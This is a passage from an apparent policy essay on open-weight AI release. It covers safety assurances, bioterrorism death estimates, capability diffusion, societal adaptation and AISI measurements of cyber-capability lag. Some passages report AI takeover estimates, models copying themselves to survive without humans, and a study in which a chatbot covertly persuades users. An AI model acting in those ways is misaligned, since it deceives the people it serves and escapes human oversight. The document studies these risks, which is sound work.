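| What the model does without external filters | The same evaluators; an outside laboratory repeats the tests (suggested) | No approval for the weights, though hosting may continue | DeepSeek's policy |
| What a capable team could make it do by changing the weights | Auditors with full access to the weights | Staged or restricted access, or suspension | Tse and colleagues |
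| A safety margin below the red lines | The ethics committee; a safety institute sees the analysis (suggested) | The developer pauses, changes the version or removes the capability | DeepSeek's policy |
| A safety case for the proposed degree of openness | A safety institute with specialists in the field | Access for vetted researchers only, a sandbox, or no release | Özcan and colleagues |
| That outside testers have finished each stage | Vetted security partners | The next stage waits | Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 |
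| That society can absorb the remaining risk | Cybersecurity and health agencies (suggested) | Release waits until defences improve | Tse and colleagues |
| New tests after a major change in training, tools or type of release | The developer, with spot checks by a regulator (suggested) | The earlier assessment no longer counts | Tse and colleagues |
| A public statement of the risks tested, the results and the reasons for release | Outside researchers and users | The regulator blocks publication until the statement is complete (suggested) | DeepSeek's policy |

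The tests on modified weights deserve priority because most of the other assurances depend on them. A safety margin means little if the developer measured it on a model that still refuses dangerous requests. The public statement is the easiest requirement to impose and the easiest for a developer to satisfy without changing anything. It would be more useful if the developer had to announce in advance which results would stop the release.

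### Who judges, and by what standard

Critics can object that the schemes look more exact than they are. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, and 程 lists quantifying the safety margin among the industry's unsolved problems. Experts can also reach different conclusions depending on what they examine. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and found that these could not yet create a pandemic pathogen on their own. The research organisation RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations agreed that an attacker still needed considerable expertise, but RAND's report was much more urgent.

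Even with fixed numerical limits, somebody would still have to judge which tests to use and what score is dangerous, and developers could train their models to stay just below the limit. It would be better to make these judgements easier to challenge by writing down the reasons and letting people outside the company examine them, as a safety case does. An internal record of a safety margin is not open to outside examination, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses.

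Self-policing is the more serious weakness. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members work for a company that wants to release its models. DeepSeek separates its evaluators from its release teams, which should make it harder to suppress bad results, but the final decision stays inside the company. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises they set for themselves when safety conflicts with profit. Meta's release of Llama 4 gives that doubt some support. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the model with open weights in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

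Outside evaluators help, but they are few and not fully independent. Concordia AI helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines, wrote another with DeepSeek's competitor Z.AI, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's request. It still published an unflattering result, which counts in its favour. A safety institute with its own funding and a legal right to see the weights would be better placed to evaluate models independently.

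### The advantage of coming second

Rules that compare a model with its rivals can also reward whoever publishes second. If a careless developer releases a model with dangerous hacking skills, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek falls to L1 in that domain and avoids the red-line analysis. The first developer in effect sets the standard for everyone who follows. A careful developer therefore has reason to wait for a rival to release first, because it may then avoid a difficult assessment.

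This is partly justified because the second model's marginal risk is lower, but that risk may not be zero. A weaker model that runs on a laptop may help more amateurs than a stronger one that needs expensive hardware, and comparing only their capabilities would miss this difference. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk across releases could address part of the problem, if a high total can block a release. A regulator could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of danger, whatever models are already available.

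The schemes also assume that a model that fails today can pass later, after more testing, better safeguards or stronger defences. Özcan and colleagues accept that this may not always happen, because some future models may be too capable for any safe tier. They would rather leave most of the world without access to such models than publish one whose developer cannot show that it is safe.

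## The case for withholding models with the most dangerous capabilities

Some researchers think that a few models should stay closed because no current test or safeguard could justify publishing them. The usual example is a model that substantially helps amateurs cause a pandemic. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) supports open release for most models but argues that some will be too risky for it, "at least initially". These models may become safe to publish once society's defences have improved.

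Supporters of withholding these models distrust safety assurances because people will combine the published weights with new data and tools that no developer can test in advance. The developer of a closed model can still step in after release. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic could not have done so if the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

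Pandemics are also unusually hard to defend against. To judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more, Seger and colleagues ask whether each side could get the knowledge anyway, whether each could use it, how many people would work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. By these tests, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because they can send out a fix automatically, which is impossible with a vaccine.

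### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that open-weight models above a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. Models above this threshold significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt was writing shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

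"In expectation" means on average over all the ways a year could go. In nearly all of them nobody would die, and in a few of them millions would. Greenblatt assumes that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that the open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Those two figures alone do not produce 100,000 deaths:

- 0.1% × 30 million deaths = 30,000 deaths a year.
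- 0.33% × 30 million deaths = about 100,000 deaths a year.
- (0.1% × 30 million) + (0.01% × 700 million) = 100,000 deaths a year.

The last line adds a hypothetical pandemic that is a tenth as likely as the first but kills 700 million people, and it contributes 70 per cent of the total. Greenblatt expects the harm to have a long tail of this kind, because the worst pandemics kill far more people than typical ones and one widely reported attack could inspire others.

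Greenblatt values each life at between $1 million and $10 million, including wider economic damage, which puts the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. For the ordinary benefits of open weights to cover this cost, they would have to add about 0.1 to 1 per cent to economic output compared with a closed release of the same models, and he doubts that they would.

### Which input moves the estimate most

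*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks the same kind of estimate into smaller steps. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti considers a hypothetical AI that enables ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. The table multiplies Righetti's central figures, giving the value before AI first and then the value with AI.

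| Group | People | Could make the virus | Of those, could carry out the rest of the plan | Would try each year, per million | Capable attempts per century |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.2 → 3.4 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

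Righetti assumes that one in five attempts would start an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from about 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, simple multiplication gives roughly 24,000 extra deaths a year. Righetti's own estimate is 12,000 because it comes from the median results of 100,000 simulations, which are barely affected by the rare runs with enormous death tolls. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, that estimate would rise to about 50,000.

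Doubling any input in such a chain doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. Righetti's range for the chance that an attack takes off is 10 to 40 per cent, a factor of four. The ranges for how many biologists would try and how many people an epidemic would kill each span a factor of 100, and a test of a model's biological skill doesn't measure either number.

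### What Greenblatt sets against the deaths

Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of open release probably outweigh the harms at this threshold. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and expects perhaps 20 per cent of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this danger by giving outside safety researchers fuller access to advanced models. Open release would also make more people aware of what AI can do, which might lead governments and companies to take the risks more seriously.

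A rough calculation shows how this could offset 100,000 deaths a year. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would only have to reduce the expected toll by one part in 16,000. But an equally small increase would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on whether open release slightly lowers or slightly raises the expected toll, which nobody can measure.

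One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which take longer to reach dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to safety research was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also accepted that the benefit would shrink substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

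Greenblatt declines to campaign for release, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He would not campaign against it at this threshold either, partly because open models are popular and the fight would be politically damaging. But he would consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model without a decision by an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly. He expects open release to become harmful on balance when models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them would probably be harmful on balance too.

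### Anthropic's position in July 2026

US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models when Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei on 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also agreed with many of the points in the industry's open letter, including that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

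Amodei named two severe risks. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this risk, since a government might train the most dangerous model in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Open weights may make this second risk worse, but banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

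He proposed export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would show whether open models pose a greater risk, and he did not want anyone to decide that in advance. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology. But he did not say what should happen to a model that fails, so his position allows withholding some models without requiring it.

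### Access without public weights

Seger and colleagues argue that developers could provide many of the benefits of open release with less risk. Developers would give outside auditors and researchers privileged access, either through a research service that allows fine-tuning while the weights stay on the developer's machines, or through a restricted download. For downloads, the developer would check each recipient's plans, past work and funding, and put a unique fingerprint on each copy where possible.

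Restricted downloads can still leak, as the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023, a week after Meta gave them to selected researchers. A research service avoids this, but it would have to provide nearly full access for researchers to study how a model works internally. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body decide who gets access and how much, so that developers can't favour friendly researchers.

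Developers could also pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. An early OpenAI trial with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but the submissions revealed little that OpenAI's own testers had missed. If a developer releases a model in stages and has to add many new safeguards between them, people would probably misuse an open version, because they could remove those safeguards.

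People can benefit from some models without access to them. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A trusted laboratory could run it under controlled conditions, and everyone could have the medicines. This would not help users who need to run a model on their own machines. For them, a less dangerous open-weight model is a better substitute than supervised access to a dangerous one.

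### If other developers release anyway

Withholding a model achieves little if a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. Greenblatt's estimate compares a world with such open models to a world with none, so the first release accounts for most of the expected deaths and later ones add much less. On his figures, if one developer held back and a rival published six months later, the delay would save about 50,000 lives in expectation. Withholding would save almost none if an equally dangerous model were already public. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up, which a later section examines.

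The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that restrictions will not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities, but the case for withholding rests mainly on the risk from amateurs. In Righetti's figures, people without a biology PhD make about a quarter of the capable attempts before AI and about four-fifths with it.

To keep dangerous weights private everywhere, governments would need China's cooperation. Amodei thinks an agreement on biological weapons may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. DeepSeek's policy suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts some limits. If cooperation fails, the alternatives are unattractive. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, argues that the only other proposal for stopping misuse of dangerous open models is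 something close to worldwide surveillance, which would arrive too late and threaten basic freedoms.

### Who profits from withholding

According to Axios, critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks say that safety rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but shares this worry. Seger and colleagues also accept that companies may use safety as an excuse. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that the company was shielding its business (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

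Rules can reduce the problem by applying the same tests to closed models and exempting less capable ones, as Amodei suggests. Open release can also strengthen large companies, which absorb outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know their tools. But even a neutral rule would affect companies unequally, because a company that sells access to a closed model could keep selling it if the weights were withheld, while a company built around open release would lose its product or have to start hosting it.

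### Estimates built on guesses

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an infectious virus, so nobody can check these estimates against past attacks. Righetti's figure for how many graduates would try rests partly on about two comparable cases in 30 years. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates implied about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure. Their 90 per cent range for total deaths with AI was wide, from 550 to 250,000 a year.

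Experts probably overestimated how much AI helped beginners with laboratory work in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2 per cent completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

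The trial suggests that the models of summer 2025 had not crossed Greenblatt's threshold, at least for laboratory work. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Models have also improved greatly since then. The forecasters said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

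Experts have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 forecasters expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median expert thought that the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but would fall back to 0.4 per cent if governments required closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Respondents assessed these measures together, so the survey does not show how much of the reduction would come from closed weights.

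Better trials can narrow the estimates of what AI enables people to do, but not of how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to reduce that second uncertainty with private information, for example about foiled plots that never became public.

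## The case for preparing society because capabilities will spread

If rivals will eventually match a withheld model, keeping it private only delays the spread of its capabilities. People who make this argument want governments to judge any restriction by what defenders accomplish before it stops working. Toner, who calls this interval the adaptation buffer, opposes restricting dangerous models indefinitely because she thinks the attempt would fail and would need very intrusive controls.

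### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the same computing power, and better training methods needed less of it. A short formula combines the two trends:

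performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h gives the number of calculations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance those calculations produce. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

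Suppose the cost of training a model to any given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year, and a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. A company with $10 million could train an equivalent after about two years, and an individual with $10,000 after a little over eight. By then, the leading developer's $100 million would buy what $1 trillion would have bought at the start. These figures are invented, but leading developers have in fact raised their budgets, which widens the gap between them and developers with less money.

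The developers that spend the most usually reach a dangerous capability first. If they look for it and tell others about it, society gets early warning, and they can use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up. However, Pilz and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge abruptly, and that some dangerous ones may come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful.

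Pilz and colleagues assume at first that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Once a leading developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, the individual in their example no longer has to wait eight years. They therefore advise developers to share advanced weights only with responsible researchers. Their mechanism supports preparing for capabilities to spread, but also avoiding anything that speeds this up.

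### What lasting restriction would take

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track who is able to build the most advanced AI by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to control smaller and smaller computers each year. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

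Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed resilience as a main defence against misuse in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that a government enforcing lasting restrictions would have to license capable models and limit access to hosted models as well as open weights, and that it would face the same demand with each new technology. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

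Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its history is a poor guide to a tool that could help someone start an epidemic. The stronger argument for preparing society is that restriction depends on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restriction alone would have no other defence ready. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help briefly, and support evaluations before release if these give defenders a head start.

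The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she also favours.

### Where society can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, offers a way to plan the work. It breaks the route from a capability to its consequences into five stages. A criminal's attack on an arms manufacturer might go like this:

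1. **Development:** a company trains a model that writes convincing messages.
2. **Diffusion:** the criminal gets access to it.
3. **Use:** the criminal sends emails tailored to the manufacturer's staff.
4. **Initial harm:** an employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. **Impact:** the criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign government.

Safety training and release conditions affect how a capability is developed and how it spreads. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and aims to reduce the resulting harm. For example, if an attacker uses it to try to steal a manufacturer's sensitive files, the manufacturer can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details, and the state can deter it with a credible threat of prosecution (avoidance). Training staff and requiring a colleague to approve access to sensitive files make the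 attack less likely to succeed (defence). Planting false documents among the real ones makes the stolen files less useful (remedy).

To choose among such measures, Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and evaluates possible responses, then puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. The results inform the next assessment. Information can come from planned training runs, tests before deployment, usage statistics and incident reports. In this account, a society is resilient if it can keep repeating the cycle. The difficulty is doing so quickly enough, since it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

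### Assessing election manipulation

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their framework with elections. In their scenario, someone uses AI to spread false media or target individual voters. Voters then hold false beliefs, or weigh the candidates differently than they otherwise would. The result may no longer reflect what voters want, and people may stop trusting elections. Bernardi and colleagues do not judge how likely this threat is or which defences deserve money.

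Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with an AI or a human trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly.

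AI can also change how people intend to vote. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that experiments in four countries often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. But the effect varies. In a US experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

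All these experiments guarantee that a conversation takes place. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate steps. If a conversation shifts support by 20 points but only 1 in 100 voters has one, the overall shift is 0.2 points, which could decide only a very close election.

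Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

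The stealth version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about a specific payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring up basic income, yet 40 per cent of the stealth group never saw it mentioned. That explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The stealth version usually made its case in a few sentences. Even so, users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

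The stealth experiment simulates a company secretly changing its own popular chatbot. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't have that audience and would have to find voters through fake accounts or text messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. A bot posing as a person would have to write at human speed, which would remove AI's advantage over a good debater, but its operator could run thousands of these conversations at once. The number of voters who would reply therefore matters most for open weights, and none of these experiments measured it.

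### Which election defences deserve money

A warning is the cheapest defence against AI persuasion that has good evidence behind it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). It did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

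Participants saw the warning before the conversation and knew they were talking to a machine. A hostile operator would not display a warning, and voters may forget one they saw in a public campaign weeks earlier. Social media and messaging platforms are better placed to show a warning when a stranger starts a political conversation.

The priorities in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

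| Measure | Type | Evidence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on fake accounts and mass messaging | Avoidance | People have to receive a message before it can persuade them, as Chen and colleagues point out; none of these experiments tested such checks | High, starting with trials |
| Warnings at the start of political conversations | Defence | Orchinik and Rand found that they roughly halved persuasion | High, because they are cheap |
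| Independent audits of popular chatbots | Defence | Velez and colleagues expect audits to reveal politicised answers; audits cannot reach private copies of open-weight models | Medium |
| Coaching human campaigners to match AI | Defence | About eight hours of coaching gave debaters no significant gain in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment | Low |
| Investigations and, in extreme cases, new elections | Remedy | Germany and Malawi have rerun elections; the persuasion experiments do not bear on this | Agree the rules in advance |

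These experiments dealt with text conversations, so they can't settle whether to fund labels for genuine photographs or detectors for fake videos.

To complete the cycle, a platform could show the warning to a random half of the users whom unknown accounts contact about politics, then compare the two groups. An electoral authority could estimate how many voters such accounts reach and publish the figure. Velez and colleagues also want future studies to measure how often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use. They cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If that share rises sharply, or bots become able to hold voters' attention, the priorities should change.

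### Who does the work and who pays

Özcan and colleagues divide the preparation among institutions:

- Public bodies and employers would teach people about AI scams and faked media, with specialised training for those who run critical infrastructure.
- National security agencies would set up teams to detect and respond to AI-related incidents, build reporting systems that work across borders, and rehearse attacks that combine disinformation with disrupted services.
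- International bodies would help countries to assess threats in the same way and share experts and emergency funds.

The same researchers argue in Transformer that specialists in each threatened field should lead. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board reviews new technologies, as one example to follow. Such bodies would tell AI safety institutes about threats in their fields and get early notice of new capabilities in return.

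With so many bodies involved, each can leave the work to another. A government could avoid this by naming one lead body for each threat, such as the electoral authority for voter manipulation, and giving that body a budget and the right to obtain data from platforms.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call US policy on resilience so far underwhelming. They think governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Restricting a company is easier, since the executive branch can act alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

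Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to share the cost of adapting to AI. They compare this with climate adaptation, which received 27 per cent of climate finance by one OECD estimate, though nothing suggests that the same share would be right for AI. Public money will probably have to cover most of the cost, because schools, hospitals and small towns need protection but have little to spend, and measures like incident reporting benefit everyone whether or not they pay. A charge on large AI developers would move some of the cost to the companies that profit, but it would miss foreign developers whose models anyone can download.

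### Measuring readiness

Readiness is better measured by how much of a harm a defence prevents and what share of the people at risk it covers than by spending or the number of plans. A warning that cuts persuasion by 48 per cent but reaches only 30 per cent of targeted voters reduces the total effect by about 14 per cent. Doubling its reach would reduce the effect more than making the warning a little more convincing.

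Defenders also need enough time to prepare. If they learn of a capability eight months before an open-weight model matches it, but need a year to get a defence working, they are exposed for four months. A government could publish this gap for each major threat and update it after every drill or incident. Officials could then see which defences to speed up and how long a release would have to be delayed to make a difference.

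### Harms that leave no room to adapt

Some capabilities may help attackers so much that no preparation is enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a powerful protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about biology, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can control access to some of these.

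Toner doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Preparation therefore cannot always replace withholding the weights. If a defence is feasible but not ready, the benefit of delaying release roughly equals the harm the defence will prevent once it is finished. The case for keeping the weights private is much stronger if nobody can describe a workable defence, even though a rival may eventually publish an equivalent model.

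### Preparation as an excuse

Critics can also object that calls for resilience ask too little of developers, since a company could publish a dangerous model, tell everyone else to adapt and pay none of the cost of adapting. Özcan and colleagues answer that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release alongside adaptation. Both principles are sound, but developers can ignore them.

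A stricter rule would count only defences that are already working, and would have someone other than the developer judge them. A promised vaccine programme or an unfunded training plan should not count. Such a rule matters most for schemes like Z.AI and Concordia AI's, in which stronger societal defences make a riskier release acceptable.

Restriction can also become an excuse if a government delays a model's release and doesn't use the time to prepare. For each delay, the government could publish a list of the defences it is meant to allow, with a date and a responsible agency for each defence.

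## How long withholding delays dangerous capabilities, and whom it delays

Withholding a model delays a capability only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. In cyberattacks, the most measured dangerous capability, the best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models from about four to seven months earlier. That is the gap between models, but the people who might use them wait for different lengths of time. A government's hackers may get an equivalent sooner by stealing or buying one. Months after a model becomes available to download, a small hospital may still lack the hardware to run it.

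### The lag in cyber skills

The most detailed measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. For each leading open-weight model, the institute looked for closed models that did about equally well on the same tests, then counted the months between their releases.

One test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as two leading closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

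The other test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. It used The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get through it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, reading and writing up to 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) in each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

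AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But Commey notes that AISI has not published the 2025 results for individual models, which makes the change hard to check.

AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are only a few of them, and they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

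By November an open-weight model had reached that higher level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June, although neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

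Other organisations get similar figures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry put GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on the cyber index of the research organisation Epoch AI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In April that year, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but their account is consistent with the independent estimates.

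### The lag differs between fields

Kimi K3 shows why DeepSeek's policy is to judge each risk separately instead of using a general ranking. When Moonshot announced the model in July, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis (2026) judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's newer Fable 5 in website-building tests. US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

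Kimi K3 was much further from the frontier in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint testing by the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models finished six and seven. In another test, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so customers may not be able to get the same performance from those models.

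GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in cyber skills than in overall ability. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. CAISI's full assessment still placed GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed US models in cyber skills.

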